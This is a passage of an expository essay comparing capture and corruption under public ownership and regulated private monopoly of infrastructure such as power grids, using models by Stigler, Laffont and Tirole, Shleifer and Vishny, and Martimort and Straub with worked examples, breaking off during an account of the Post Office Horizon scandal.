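# Capture and corruption under public ownership and regulated private monopoly, from utilities to frontier AI compute

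## The two regimes and what capture means

Some infrastructure is a bottleneck because users cannot do without it and rivals cannot readily duplicate it. A power grid is the standard example, and water mains, railway track and gas pipelines are others. States control the operators of such facilities in two main ways. Under public ownership, the state or a municipality owns the operator and has the final say over its budget, managers and use. Under regulated private monopoly, private investors own the operator, and a public regulator sets its prices, profits or service duties. Most of the long debate between the two concerns price and efficiency. A narrower question is how insiders use the facility for private or partisan ends under each arrangement. That question now also arises for frontier compute, which is the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run the most capable AI models.

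Both regimes are common. Private firms own and operate much of the essential utility infrastructure in the United States outside the water sector, according to *Economic Regulation of Utility Infrastructure* (2024). McGaughey's *Is public ownership or privatisation better?* (2025) puts public ownership of water in wealthy countries at 90%, though he is arguing for public ownership of monopolies in general and his figures support that case. A single sector can contain both regimes. In 2017, private utilities served 71% of US electricity customers, municipal and other publicly owned utilities served 16%, and customer-owned cooperatives served the remaining 13%, according to Joskow and Schmalensee's *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.* (2024).

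### Why some infrastructure tends to monopoly

*Regulation of Natural Monopoly* (Joskow 2007) defines a single-product firm as a natural monopoly when it can supply any quantity the market demands more cheaply than two or more firms could. The simplest cost function with this property is C = F + cq, where F is a fixed cost, c is the cost of serving one more user and q is the number of users. Average cost is then F/q + c, which falls as q grows.

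Suppose a town's grid costs $10 million a year for wires and substations, however many households it serves, plus $100 a year for each household. The average annual cost per household is $1,100 with 10,000 households and $200 with 100,000. If two rival grids split the 100,000 households evenly, the average rises to $300, and the town pays $30 million a year instead of $20 million because the second grid needs its own wires and substations along the same streets.

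A newcomer that expects to win half the town therefore cannot break even below $300, which leaves the incumbent room to charge well over its own cost of $200. The right price is not obvious either. Serving one more household costs only $100, but a price of $100 would leave the whole $10 million fixed cost unpaid. Somebody has to decide how users or taxpayers will cover that cost, and outsiders mostly have to ask the operator how large it is.

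Technology changes which parts of an industry are natural monopolies. Joskow and Schmalensee note that until the 1980s, academics and policymakers widely believed electricity generation was a natural monopoly, like transmission and distribution. Few now believe this of generation, and many places have opened it to competition while transmission and distribution remain monopolies. An incumbent has an interest in being treated as a natural monopoly even after its costs no longer justify it.

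### Forms of public ownership

Public operators take four main legal forms, which differ in how independent the operator is from the politicians who control it. The usual pattern is described below, though details vary by country.

| Form | Who appoints its leaders | Who funds it | Who audits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government department | A minister heads it; civil servants run it | The legislature votes its budget, and its income usually goes to the treasury | The national audit office |
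| Statutory corporation, which has its own founding law | A minister or the head of government names the board, sometimes with the legislature's consent | Its own charges, plus borrowing that the state often guarantees | Whichever auditor the founding law names |
| State company, under ordinary company law | A ministry or holding agency votes the state's shares to elect the board | Its own charges, commercial debt and new capital from the state | A private audit firm, and in many countries the state auditor too |
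| Municipal utility | The mayor or the council | Local charges and municipal bonds | The city's auditor or an outside firm |

The British Post Office was a government department until 1969, when Parliament made it a statutory corporation. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal power producer, is also a statutory corporation, with a board nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Vattenfall is a company wholly owned by the Swedish state. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, the largest municipal utility in the United States, has about 1.6 million electricity customers.

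A department's accounts are open to the legislature, but its minister can give it orders directly. The board of a state company, which is further from the minister, has more standing to refuse such orders, but it can also plead commercial confidentiality when asked about a contract. These forms of public ownership usually give one authority several roles that the private regime separates. American cities that bought their local networks in the 1920s and 1930s also regulated them directly, so the body that appointed the managers could also approve the tariff and decide what to do with any surplus.

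### Regulated private monopoly

A private monopoly begins with a licence or franchise, which gives it a right to serve an area. This right is exclusive in practice and carries duties of service. In the earliest days of electricity, US municipalities awarded these franchises by competitive bidding. States began to hand the task to independent commissions in 1905, and Texas was the last to do so, in 1975. A commission has three to seven members. The governor typically appoints them and the legislature approves them, but voters elect them in ten states.

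The commission sets prices in a rate case, a public proceeding that resembles a trial. The utility proposes new rates and files its costs for a "test year". Commission staff and intervenors, such as consumer advocates or large industrial customers, file evidence against it. The commission then fixes the total revenue that the utility may collect, divides it among classes of customer and designs the tariffs. Any side may appeal to the courts, and more and more cases end in a settlement that the commission approves. Joskow and Schmalensee write the total for a given year as

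R = O&M + D + r × RAB + F

where O&M is operating cost, D is depreciation, RAB is the regulatory asset base (what the firm invested, less the depreciation so far), r is the allowed rate of return and F now stands for other costs such as property taxes. In short, allowed revenue equals operating cost plus depreciation plus the allowed return on the asset base. This is rate-of-return regulation, also known as cost-of-service regulation.

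The contested term is r. In Joskow and Schmalensee's illustration, debt at 8% supplies half of a firm's capital, preferred stock at 6% supplies a tenth, and ordinary shares supply the remaining 40%. The interest on the debt is on record, but the return that shareholders require is an estimate. If the commission sets that return at 10%, r comes to 8.6%, and a firm with a $2 billion asset base may collect $172 million a year for its investors. At 11%, the firm may collect $8 million a year more. No outsider can show that 10% was right and 11% wrong, so the estimate is an attractive target for influence. If r exceeds what investors really require, the firm also gains by expanding its asset base beyond what its customers need, as Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued in 1962.

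Commissions can refuse, or "disallow", costs that they find unreasonable. In 2023, Georgia's commission disallowed $3.3 billion of the cost of two new nuclear units at the Vogtle plant. But since the Supreme Court's *Hope* decision of 1944, US regulators have had to leave a utility a reasonable opportunity to recover costs that it incurred efficiently, with a fair return. Commissions also differ in their resources for contesting a utility's figures. Among 14 states that Joskow surveyed, commission staffs ranged from 27 people in Vermont to 1,218 in California.

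Under a price cap, the regulator instead sets a ceiling that rises each year with retail prices less a fixed percentage X for expected productivity gains, hence the name RPI-X. With inflation at 3% and X at 2%, prices may rise by 1%. A firm that cuts its costs faster than X keeps the difference until the next review, so it has a strong reason to economise and, unless the regulator also polices quality, some reason to skimp on it. In practice, regulators combine the two methods. Joskow (2024), in *The Expansion of Incentive (Performance Based) Regulation of Electricity Distribution and Transmission*, finds that US regulators of electricity distribution never rely on a simple cap alone. Formal reviews typically take place every three to five years and reset prices from costs, so the argument over the firm's true costs returns each time.

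Britain once regulated its energy networks under RPI-X but has moved to a hybrid called RIIO (revenue = incentives + innovation + outputs). GEMA, the authority that governs the energy regulator Ofgem, describes the current version as based on regulatory asset value, with outputs and revenues fixed in advance. It runs from April 2026 to March 2031 under Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations for the Electricity Transmission, Gas Distribution and Gas Transmission* sectors. National Grid's transmission business asked for £5,705.7 million of core baseline spending, and Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025) for the company allowed £4,884.2 million, a cut of 14.4%. The cut may mean that the regulator was strict, or equally that the company expected a cut and asked for more than it needed.

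### Capture and corruption

Corruption is the abuse of entrusted power for private gain, such as bribery, kickbacks and embezzlement. Capture means steering a public body's decisions towards a special interest and away from the public interest, by legal or illegal means. The two overlap when a utility bribes a commissioner for a higher tariff. A utility that wins the same tariff through sustained lobbying, or by letting commissioners see that good jobs await them, has captured the commission but may not have broken any law.

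Corruption can also occur without an outside interest. In *What Anti-Corruption Policy Can Learn from Theories of Sector Regulation*, Estache and Wren-Lewis (2010) describe Liberia in the early 1980s, where one of them worked. Friends, relatives and allies of the president or of powerful ministers held many of the management posts at the major utilities, and jobs given to others as favours swelled the payroll below them. The country's shipping registry had earned over $24 million a year, but within two years of President Doe's coup its revenue had fallen to a third of that. A US State Department investigation suggested that the finance minister had been collecting the fees in cash at the harbour. Estache and Wren-Lewis acknowledge that this is one anecdote from a collapsing state, but it illustrates two kinds of corruption that are often conflated, the use of jobs as political favours and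 the theft of revenue.

The modern theory of capture starts with George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. Industries seek four favours from the state: direct subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hurt substitutes or help complements, and price-fixing. Entry control is usually worth more to them than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Industries win these favours because each member of a small industry has much at stake, while a voter who loses a few dollars has little reason to study the matter. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where long rail hauls made trucks less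 of a threat, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

A power grid differs from trucking because a licensed monopoly already has control of entry, so it wants a generous price and protection from substitutes from the state. But Stigler's interest in the subject came from electricity. He and Claire Friedland had found no evidence that regulation lowered electricity prices for consumers, as ProMarket (2022), the journal of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, recounts. That result is as consistent with an honest but ill-informed regulator as with a captured one. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not occur in the 1971 article, and a fifty-year reassessment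 on ProMarket argues that Stigler "overclaims" in his most famous line. It is safer to read the thesis as an account of what industries want and when they are likely to get it than as a law about regulation.

Stigler's account has no place for an honest decision-maker who decides wrongly, but Laffont and Tirole (1991) include one in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. In their model, Congress means well but depends on an agency to find out the firm's costs, and the agency can hide what it finds but cannot forge evidence. In the town grid example, suppose the fixed cost is really $8 million and the agency's auditors discover this. If they report that they could not establish the figure, Congress may have to allow for $10 million, since a firm whose costs really were that high would otherwise fail. The operator then keeps $2 million a year. This is an information rent, the extra profit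 an operator keeps because outsiders do not know its true costs, and it is the most the operator would pay each year for the auditors' silence. The payment need not be cash. In their 1988 working paper, Laffont and Tirole call monetary bribes feasible but uncommon, and think the hope of a later job with the firm is more pervasive. The other inducements they list are personal ties, an industry's restraint in criticising the agency in public, and campaign money for politicians with power over the agency.

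Estache and Wren-Lewis base their classification on the contrast between capture of decisions, which targets whoever sets the policy or the price, and capture of information, which targets a supervisor, such as an auditor, who reports to someone higher up. They then ask whether the means are legal or illegal, and whether the aim is to shape the rules before they exist (*ex ante*) or to bend their application afterwards (*ex post*). Capture may also be direct, aimed at the agency itself, or indirect, through somebody with power over it. Bribing an auditor to conceal profits is illegal, direct, *ex post* capture of information. Donations to legislators to block a law opening the market to rivals are usually legal, and they aim at decisions *ex ante*. These distinctions are useful in practice because banning one form of capture may simply lead people to use another.

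Estache and Wren-Lewis were writing about the capture of regulatory agencies, usually by the regulated firm. They also name trade unions that want more jobs than the service needs, industrial customers who want households to pay more, and connected users who resist paying to extend the network. Under public ownership these groups matter more, and the ruling party and the operator's own managers join them. The bodies that can be captured are then the operator itself and the ministry that owns it. Managers of a state company who hide losses from their minister are exploiting their control of information, much as a private utility does when it hides its costs from a regulatory commission.

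Capture is not always a net loss. One model that Estache and Wren-Lewis cite implies that a regulator biased towards the industry may keep investment coming when a government cannot credibly promise that investors will recover their sunk costs. They add that most of the theory, and what evidence exists, suggests the opposite.

### Mixed forms and shared channels

Many operators fall between the two regimes. The Scottish government owns Scottish Water, but an independent commission limits its charges. The Italian finance ministry owns just under a quarter of Enel, a listed company that runs most of Italy's local electricity network, and an independent regulator sets the network tariffs. The state therefore earns dividends from prices that another state body is supposed to restrain. State stakes in AI firms raise the same problem.

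Whatever the legal form, insiders have five main channels for turning a bottleneck to their own ends:

- secrecy, or control over what outsiders can learn about costs and use;
- appointments, both patronage (posts in return for loyalty) and the revolving door between regulators and the firms they regulate;
- contracts, through inflated costs and kickbacks from suppliers;
- political money, from lawful lobbying and donations to the bribery of lawmakers;
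- lenient enforcement, when an owner or a regulator knows of a breach and lets it pass.

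## How ownership changes the payoff from collusion

Most of these channels need two people to cooperate, one inside the operator and one with power over it. What they can gain, and at whose expense, depends partly on who owns the operator. According to *State ownership and corruption*, few theoretical models connect ownership with corruption. Two that do rest on opposite views of the state. *Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) assumes that politicians know a firm is wasteful and want it to stay that way. *Privatization and Corruption* (Martimort and Straub, 2006) assumes that the public would stop the waste if it knew about it, but that the official who should report it may have a reason to keep quiet.

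### Bargaining over jobs, subsidies and bribes

The politician in Shleifer and Vishny's model wants a firm to hire people it does not need. They may be his supporters, or members of a union whose backing he wants, and they earn more than they could elsewhere. The manager, who also stands for the private shareholders, wants profit. The politician can offer him a subsidy from the treasury, and each can offer the other a bribe. Their payoffs are

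politician: B(L) − C(T) + b

manager: απ + T − wL − b

L is the number of excess workers, w is the wage of each, and B(L) is the dollar value to the politician of hiring them. T is the subsidy's net cost to the treasury. C(T) is the political trouble the subsidy causes the politician, which is usually less than T because he is spending other people's money. The firm would earn π without the excess workers, and private owners are entitled to a share α of its profit. The manager pays the politician a bribe b, which is negative if the politician pays the manager.

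Shleifer and Vishny separate the right to a firm's profit from control over its decisions. In a conventional state firm, the treasury owns the profit and the politician controls hiring. In what they call a regulated firm, shareholders own the profit but the politician still controls hiring, through regulation. Managers control hiring in a fully private firm and in a "corporatised" state firm, where the government keeps the profit.

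Control over hiring determines what the politician and the manager can each do if they fail to agree, so transferring it changes who pays whom. A politician who controls hiring can fill the firm with supporters until the profit is gone, so the manager will pay him to hold back. If control passes to the manager, he can refuse to hire any supporters, and the politician has to pay him to take them on.

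An invented example illustrates the size of the swing. Suppose the firm would earn $8 million a year, every ten excess workers cost it $1 million, and L is measured in tens of workers and T in millions of dollars. Let B(L) = 2L − L²/20 and C(T) = T²/20. The first excess workers are worth twice their wages to the politician and later ones are worth less, while each further million of subsidy causes him more trouble than the last. If the two sides split any gain from a deal equally, as Shleifer and Vishny assume, the results are as follows.

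| Arrangement | Excess workers, without bribes | Cost to the treasury, without bribes | Bribe, if the two can pay each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| State firm, politician controls hiring | 100 | $10.0 million | None |
| Private firm, politician controls hiring | 140 | $6.0 million | Manager pays politician $7.2 million |
| Private firm, manager controls hiring | 78 | $12.2 million | Politician pays manager $5.0 million |

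Once the politician and the manager can bribe each other, all three firms end up with 100 excess workers and $10 million from the treasury. They draw on the treasury until the last dollar of subsidy causes a dollar's worth of trouble, hire until the last worker is worth his wage to the politician, and settle the rest in cash. Ownership and control then affect only the size and direction of the bribe. This is a version of the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain and pay each other freely will reach the same allocation whoever held the rights at the start. The result is efficient only for the politician and the manager, because the public takes no part in the bargain.

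Privatising a utility while keeping close political control of it is risky, because private profit gives the politician who controls the firm's hiring something to extract. In the example, he can take it as jobs, in which case the private firm employs 40 more unneeded workers than the state firm did, or as a bribe. Shleifer and Vishny think this might explain why private firms in Italy and the Philippines paid such large bribes to the politicians who controlled them through regulation. The example exaggerates the danger for an American utility, because a commission that must leave the firm a reasonable opportunity to earn a fair return cannot push its profit to zero.

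Shleifer and Vishny consider unlimited bribery unrealistic. Bribes are illegal in most countries, and no court will enforce the deal, so a politician who has taken a bribe can demand another. Without bribes, it matters a great deal who controls hiring. Giving that control to the private firm's manager cuts the number of excess workers from 140 to 78, but the treasury spends twice as much because the politician must now pay the firm to hire excess workers, when previously he could order it to.

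Giving the manager a larger share of the profit after that makes no further difference in the basic model. To explain why privatisation has any effect of its own, Shleifer and Vishny add a "decency constraint", under which a politician cannot openly subsidise a firm whose owners are already doing well. A sufficiently profitable firm that controls its own hiring then gets no subsidy and, if there are no bribes, takes on no unneeded workers. A loss-making firm can go on trading jobs for subsidies whoever owns it. Shleifer and Vishny report that Russian privatisation roughly followed this pattern, with very unprofitable firms still receiving subsidies and restructuring little.

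When the politician controls a private firm's hiring in this model, the manager's bribe cuts the number of excess workers from 140 to 100 but raises the subsidy from $6 million to $10 million. Shleifer and Vishny see the bribe as another argument against political control, even though it reduces overstaffing, because the manager is only paying to undo part of the damage that control caused.

The model also barely addresses capture by the regulated firm itself. Estache and Wren-Lewis point out that models of this type assume a government that other interests, notably trade unions, have already captured. If the government is honest, it is unclear whether keeping it away from the firm reduces capture.

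### Paying for silence

Shleifer and Vishny chose their approach because they doubted that the state's ignorance explains much. British politicians kept inefficient coal mines open even though everyone involved knew which ones were inefficient. Shleifer and Vishny accept that the state may be poorly informed about new and uncertain projects, such as those in research and development. A network utility probably falls in between. Its overstaffing may be obvious, but outsiders would find it much harder to establish its true cost of capital or the proper price of a new substation.

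Laffont and Tirole's model is the better guide to such cases. It has three levels: the public (or a legislature acting for it), a supervisor and a firm. The supervisor can hide proof that the firm's costs are low but cannot invent it.

In the example of the town grid with 100,000 households, suppose now that the uncertain figure is the annual running cost per connection, either $90 or $100. If the supervisor keeps quiet, a firm with costs of $90 can pass for a high-cost firm and keep an information rent of $10 per household, or $1 million a year. In general, the rent is Δθ × q̄, where Δθ is the gap between the two unit costs and q̄ is the output the public would order from a high-cost firm.

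A firm gains from bribing its supervisor to stay silent only when the firm is efficient and the supervisor can prove it, because an inefficient firm has nothing to hide. If half of all firms are efficient, and supervisors find proof in 60% of those cases, firms have a reason to bribe in 30% of all cases. The probabilities of corruption below apply only within that 30%.

A bribe is also worth less to the supervisor than it costs the firm, because the two must hide it and risk a penalty, and because a favour in kind may be something the supervisor would not have bought for himself. The models represent this with a number k between 0 and 1, so that a bribe of x dollars is worth kx to the supervisor. If k is 0.7, a firm with $1 million of rent can offer a bribe worth at most $700,000 to him, and the public can keep him honest by paying him slightly more than that whenever he produces proof. No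 regulator receives such a payment in practice, but Martimort and Straub say the reward can stand for perquisites, prestige and career prospects.

When the public knows k, it can always outbid the firm for less than the firm's whole rent, so bribery never happens. Economists call this the collusion-proofness principle. The threat of bribery still costs the public money, because it has to pay the reward. The public may also prefer to shrink the rent by reimbursing more of the firm's actual costs and letting it keep less of any saving. Estache and Wren-Lewis note that this weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs. A utility sector without bribery scandals may therefore still have weaker incentives and higher costs because of capture.

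### When the treasury can pay the firm

Martimort and Straub use these three levels, calling the supervisor a politician, and add a simple distinction between public and private ownership. The treasury can make payments to the firm under public ownership but not under private ownership, where the firm has to cover its costs from what users pay, at a price the state still regulates.

Payments from the treasury create what the economist János Kornai called a soft budget constraint, the expectation that the state will cover an operator's losses. If the managers of a public grid cut its fixed cost by $1 million, the treasury reduces its grant by $1 million, and the managers gain nothing. In the model, the public firm makes no cost-reducing investment. This extreme result depends on the assumption that the state cannot commit to rewarding an investment that no court could verify.

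A private firm does invest, because a lower fixed cost allows a lower break-even price, which brings in more users. An efficient firm earns its hidden $10 on each one, but it keeps this rent only if the supervisor finds no proof. An honest supervisor who finds proof reports it, and the firm loses the rent. A corrupt one takes the whole rent as a bribe, because he has all the bargaining power in this model. Either way, good supervision reduces the firm's reason to invest.

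Martimort and Straub also make k uncertain, since some supervisors can take a bribe more easily, or with fewer scruples, than others. The firm and the supervisor know k, but the public knows only its distribution. To deter every supervisor, the public would have to offer a reward equal to the whole rent, $1 million in the town's case. It does better to offer a fraction k* of the rent and accept some corruption. A supervisor whose k is below k* reports his proof and takes the reward, while one whose k is above k* takes the bribe. F(k*) is now the share of supervisors whose k is below k*, rather than a fixed cost, and f(k*) is the density of supervisors at k*. The probability of corruption is 1 − F(k*).

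Under public ownership, the best cut-off satisfies

k* + [λ/(1+λ)] · F(k*)/f(k*) = 1

where λ is the cost of public funds, the loss to the economy, beyond the money itself, from raising one more dollar of tax. Suppose that λ is 0.3, so that a dollar of revenue costs the economy $1.30, and that k is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. F(k*) is then simply k*, f(k*) is 1, and the equation gives k* = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ) = 1.3/1.6 = 0.8125. The public offers a reward of $812,500, and 18.75% of supervisors take the bribe instead.

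The public stops at a reward of about $812,500 because raising it further would cost more than it saves. An extra $10,000 would make another 1% of supervisors honest. For each of them, the treasury would save $1 million of rent and pay the reward, a net saving of about $187,500. Each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents, so that saving is worth 1.3 times as much. Averaged over all supervisors, the gain is about $2,440 each. But the 81.25% who were already honest would also collect the extra $10,000. That money is a transfer and not itself a loss, but the tax needed to fund it would cost the economy about $2,440 per supervisor, which cancels the gain.

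Corruption therefore rises with the cost of public funds, λ, because paying for honesty is more expensive for a state that collects taxes badly. The probability of corruption is about 8% when λ is 0.1 and 33% when λ is 1.

### When the treasury cannot

Under private ownership, an honest report allows the regulator to lower the price. It doesn't save the treasury money, because the treasury was not paying the firm. The price falls by more than the running cost does. If running costs turn out to be $10 lower, the bill can fall by $10 at once. The lower bill attracts more use, which spreads the fixed cost over more units and lets the bill fall a little further. For each dollar of lower running cost, the break-even price falls by roughly 1 + λ̃ dollars. Martimort and Straub call λ̃ the shadow cost of the firm's break-even constraint. It is the private counterpart of λ and measures the harm from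 having to raise one more dollar from users through a higher price.

An honest report is thus worth about 1 + λ̃ dollars to consumers for each dollar of rent, while the supervisor's reward still comes out of the state budget at a cost of 1 + λ per dollar. Weighing these against each other as before gives, when the gap between high and low costs is small,

k* + [λ/(1+λ)] · F(k*)/f(k*) ≈ (1+λ̃)/(1+λ)

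With the same even distribution of k, the cut-off becomes (1 + λ̃)/(1 + 2λ). Keeping λ at 0.3 gives these results.

| Ownership | λ̃ | Cut-off k* | Probability of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | (does not apply) | 0.8125 | 18.75% |
| Private | 0.1 | 0.6875 | 31.25% |
| Private | 0.3 | 0.8125 | 18.75% |
| Private | 0.5 | 0.9375 | 6.25% |

The comparison depends on whether λ̃ is smaller or larger than λ. By this equation, private ownership brings more corruption when raising a dollar from users costs less than raising it from taxpayers, and less corruption when it costs more.

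Which case applies to a bottleneck depends on the share of the price that pays for fixed cost and on how strongly users respond to price. In the model's pricing formula, λ̃/(1 + λ̃) equals that share multiplied by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. Half of the town grid's $200 bill pays for fixed cost. If a 10% price rise reduced use by about 2%, λ̃ would be about 0.1, and if it reduced use by about 7%, λ̃ would be about 0.5. The lower figure seems more plausible for most users of a bottleneck, because they cannot easily do without it. On these assumptions, the model predicts more collusion under regulated private monopoly than under public ownership.

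That is a weaker argument against private ownership than it sounds, because the public in this model chooses how much corruption to tolerate and tolerates more where it does less harm. An inflated price that hardly anyone can avoid mainly moves money from households to the firm and its supervisor. The model gives a bribed official's dollar the same weight as a household's. Someone who gives the official's dollar less weight would choose a higher reward and get less corruption under both regimes.

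Martimort and Straub's 2006 draft contradicts itself on this point. Its Proposition 5 states that private ownership brings more corruption if and only if λ̃ is larger than λ, and the discussion after it names water and transport, with their heavy fixed costs, as the likeliest sectors. But the equation just above the proposition implies that private ownership brings more corruption when λ̃ is smaller than λ. So does the draft's estimate that consumers gain 1 + λ̃ per dollar of rent from an honest report, since a higher λ̃ then makes honesty worth more. The equation's result would also hold if the supervisor earned a salary that nobody could adjust, because a λ̃ below λ would go with a lower mark-up, more users and a larger rent to hide, and hence with more bribery. The figures above therefore follow the equation.

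The abstract of the published version does not resolve the matter. In *Infrastructure privatization and changes in corruption patterns*, Martimort and Straub (2009) claim there only that privatisation in some cases encourages investment and also allows more corruption. The equation produces such cases, because investment lowers the private firm's fixed cost, which lowers λ̃ and so raises the probability of corruption. But the sectors at risk are then those that can cover their fixed costs from users fairly easily, in countries where taxes are costly to raise. Heavily subsidised water and rail systems are less likely to be at risk.

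### Who pays and who notices

Under public ownership the treasury pays the $1 million hidden rent. If the grid belongs to a national government with ten million taxpayers, each of them pays about ten cents a year. The households on the grid pay the same price whether or not the supervisor has hidden his proof, so they have no reason to suspect anything from their bills. If a private firm owns the grid, the households pay for the rent through their bills, and each of the 100,000 pays $11 more than it should when λ̃ is 0.1, or $15 more when λ̃ is 0.5.

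Martimort and Straub argue that the more people stand to lose from corruption, the more they look into it. They add that a government can easily blame a small tax rise on the economy, whereas households can see their electricity bills, so they expect corruption to be more visible under private ownership, whatever its true extent. In *Privatization*, a World Bank blog post, Amin describes the move to private ownership as a change from soft budgets to "soft price" regulation. He adds that soft budgets weigh more on richer people, who pay more tax, while soft prices weigh more on the middle class, who use the services most. Martimort and Straub think this shift helps to explain why so many Latin Americans came to dislike privatisation, but their evidence is a set of correlations in opinion surveys, and Amin calls it far from conclusive.

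The argument about visibility has a gap. When a supervisor in the model hides his proof, the price stays the same when it should have fallen, and a household would have to know the firm's true costs to notice. In practice, price rises after privatisation also often have innocent causes. In the studies that Martimort and Straub review, prices may have risen in about half of all privatisations, partly because governments had held them well below cost. Customers who blame corruption for every increase will often be wrong, and they may miss the cases in which a good regulator would have ordered a cut.

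Estache and Wren-Lewis argue that a large electorate may be nearly powerless to prevent capture, while a ministry of finance that is losing money has the motive and the means to stop it. A hundred thousand households losing $11 each, or $1.1 million in total, may be less effective at preventing capture than a single budget official who has to find $1 million. Large industrial customers are the best organised to object in a rate case, but they may be content with a settlement that shifts the cost on to everyone else.

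The difference is smaller for a municipal utility, because its customers and local taxpayers are largely the same people. They would lose roughly the same $10 each either way, though a shortfall in the city budget is probably harder to trace than a higher tariff.

Martimort and Straub also add checks by consumers to their model, but their formula does not support their claim that these checks unambiguously reduce the threat of corruption. If consumers catch one corrupt supervisor in five, and λ̃ is 0.1, the best cut-off falls from 0.69 to 0.49, so the share of supervisors who take the bribe rises from 31% to 51%, and 41% take it and escape detection. This happens because the public spends less on rewards once consumers do some of the checking, while the formula leaves out a supervisor's fear of being caught. The claim therefore rests on intuition as it stands, though adding that fear to the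 formula could well produce the result they claim.

### Private firms that receive public money

In Martimort and Straub's model, the two regimes differ only because the treasury cannot pay a private firm. If it could pay and collect from a private firm as freely as it does with a public one, the price would no longer have to cover the whole fixed cost. The state would raise each extra dollar from users or taxpayers, whichever was cheaper, until λ̃ equalled λ. The right-hand side of the equation would then be 1, and the probability of corruption 18.75%, under both regimes.

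The rule often fails in practice. Shleifer and Vishny note that many private firms in Europe and the United States get subsidies and tax breaks in return for hiring more people or locating in particular areas, and they cite the American government's support for the car maker Chrysler. Olofsgård and Desai's *The Costs of Political Influence* uses surveys of about 8,000 firms in 40 developing countries to argue that influential firms give up some control over their own decisions in exchange for subsidies and protection, and that this can harm their performance. This is close to the trade between politician and manager in Shleifer and Vishny's model, except that here the firm had influence to begin with.

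Some theorists also depart from the rule. The standard model of a regulated monopoly that Estache and Wren-Lewis set out includes a payment from the government. Iossa and Martimort (2014), in *Corruption in PPPs, Incentives and Contract Incompleteness*, study contracts under which the state compensates a contractor for shocks to its revenue. Only the contractor knows how large the shock was, so it can gain by exaggerating, and an official who checks its figures could take a bribe to accept them. Collusion over subsidies, which Martimort and Straub associate with public ownership, can therefore also arise in a contract with a private firm.

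Money also flows from private operators to the treasury. Auriol and Picard cite a survey of 600 concession contracts around the world. In most of them, the government chose the bidder who offered it the largest payment or annual fee rather than the one who offered users the lowest tariff. The operator then has to recover that payment from its customers. Estache and Wren-Lewis would rely on the finance ministry to resist capture, but in such cases the ministry has been paid in advance for tolerating high prices.

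Some public operators have the hard budget that Martimort and Straub's model assigns to private ones. A statutory corporation or municipal utility that covers its costs from its own charges, with no grant and no guarantee on its debts, counts as private in the model even though the state owns all of it. Collusion at such an operator would show up in its tariff. A private grid that everyone expects the government to rescue would count as at least partly public, since its owners can hope to pass their losses to the treasury while keeping the profits.

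Shleifer and Vishny's decency constraint gives the owners of a private firm that wants public money a reason to hide its profits. A politician can defend a subsidy to an operator that seems to be struggling, but the same subsidy to a visibly rich one may cause a scandal. How poor an operator looks depends largely on what its managers let outsiders see of its costs.

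## Secrecy and control of information

Managers who control what outsiders see can hide low costs, which lets the operator keep an information rent, and hide failures, which lets it avoid penalties, repairs and awkward questions. An operator's staff are supposed to report costs, faults and decisions to their managers, who report to the board. The board reports to the state as owner or to the regulator, and both of these answer to the legislature and the public. Anyone along this route can withhold bad news or soften it.

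A minister responsible for a state-owned operator shares the embarrassment when it fails, and can often use the law to keep the failure secret. A regulator has less to lose from exposing a private monopoly's failures, but usually has to rely on the firm's own figures.

### Secrecy under public ownership

British ministers have several legal ways to keep a public operator's affairs secret. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, civil servants and government contractors commit a crime if they make damaging disclosures about defence, security or international relations, and they cannot argue in their defence that the public needed to know. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public body for its records, but the body may refuse to safeguard national security. If a minister certifies that this exemption applies, only a tribunal can overturn the certificate.

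Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a map of a grid's weak points would help a saboteur. Secrecy can also spare a government embarrassment. After a fire at the state-owned Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report of the official inquiry, partly because he feared that the US Congress would refuse to share nuclear secrets with Britain. The report became public only in 1988. Classified AI projects would probably fall under similar rules.

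Ministers may also take the largest decisions about a public operator, such as whether to build a power station, in cabinet, and governments normally keep cabinet papers closed for 20 years. In 2009, a tribunal ordered the release of cabinet minutes about the Iraq war, but the justice secretary vetoed the order. A US utility commission, by contrast, must justify its rate decisions in written orders.

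Accounts can hide a good deal even where no secrecy law applies. Suppose the town in the earlier examples runs its grid as a town department, so the $20 million its customers pay each year goes into the town's general fund. The council could spend $3 million of that on a stadium, or use $3 million of property tax to cover losses on the grid, and the town's budget would balance either way. If the town publishes only combined totals for wages, vehicles and pensions across all departments, outsiders can't tell which it did. A state company with its own accounts avoids this problem, though the minister has less direct control over its managers.

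### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The British Post Office is such a company. Self-employed postmasters run most of its branches, and from 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system from the technology firm Fujitsu. Bugs in Horizon sometimes made it appear that money was missing. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew this before the system reached the branches, and that a number of senior Post Office employees knew or should have known. The Post Office nevertheless insisted that Horizon's data was always accurate. It held postmasters liable for the missing money and, in England and Wales, prosecuted many of them itself. Courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, and the inquiry put the number eligible for redress at about 10,000.

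The Department for Business and Trade (2024), which oversees the Post Office for the state, gave the inquiry a detailed account of what ministers heard. The department has an interest in blaming the Post Office, so its admissions about its own conduct are more credible than its complaints about the company. Its account includes these episodes.

| Date | What people at the Post Office knew | What reached the owner |
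|---|---|---|
| 2004 | An expert report in a dispute with one postmaster blamed defects in Horizon for her shortfalls | Nothing; even the managing director did not hear of it |
| November 2010 | A manager had learned days earlier of a bug and of remote access to branch accounts | A briefing that Horizon was robust |
| July 2013 | A lawyer's memo, the Clarke advice, undermined the credibility of a key prosecution witness | Nothing |
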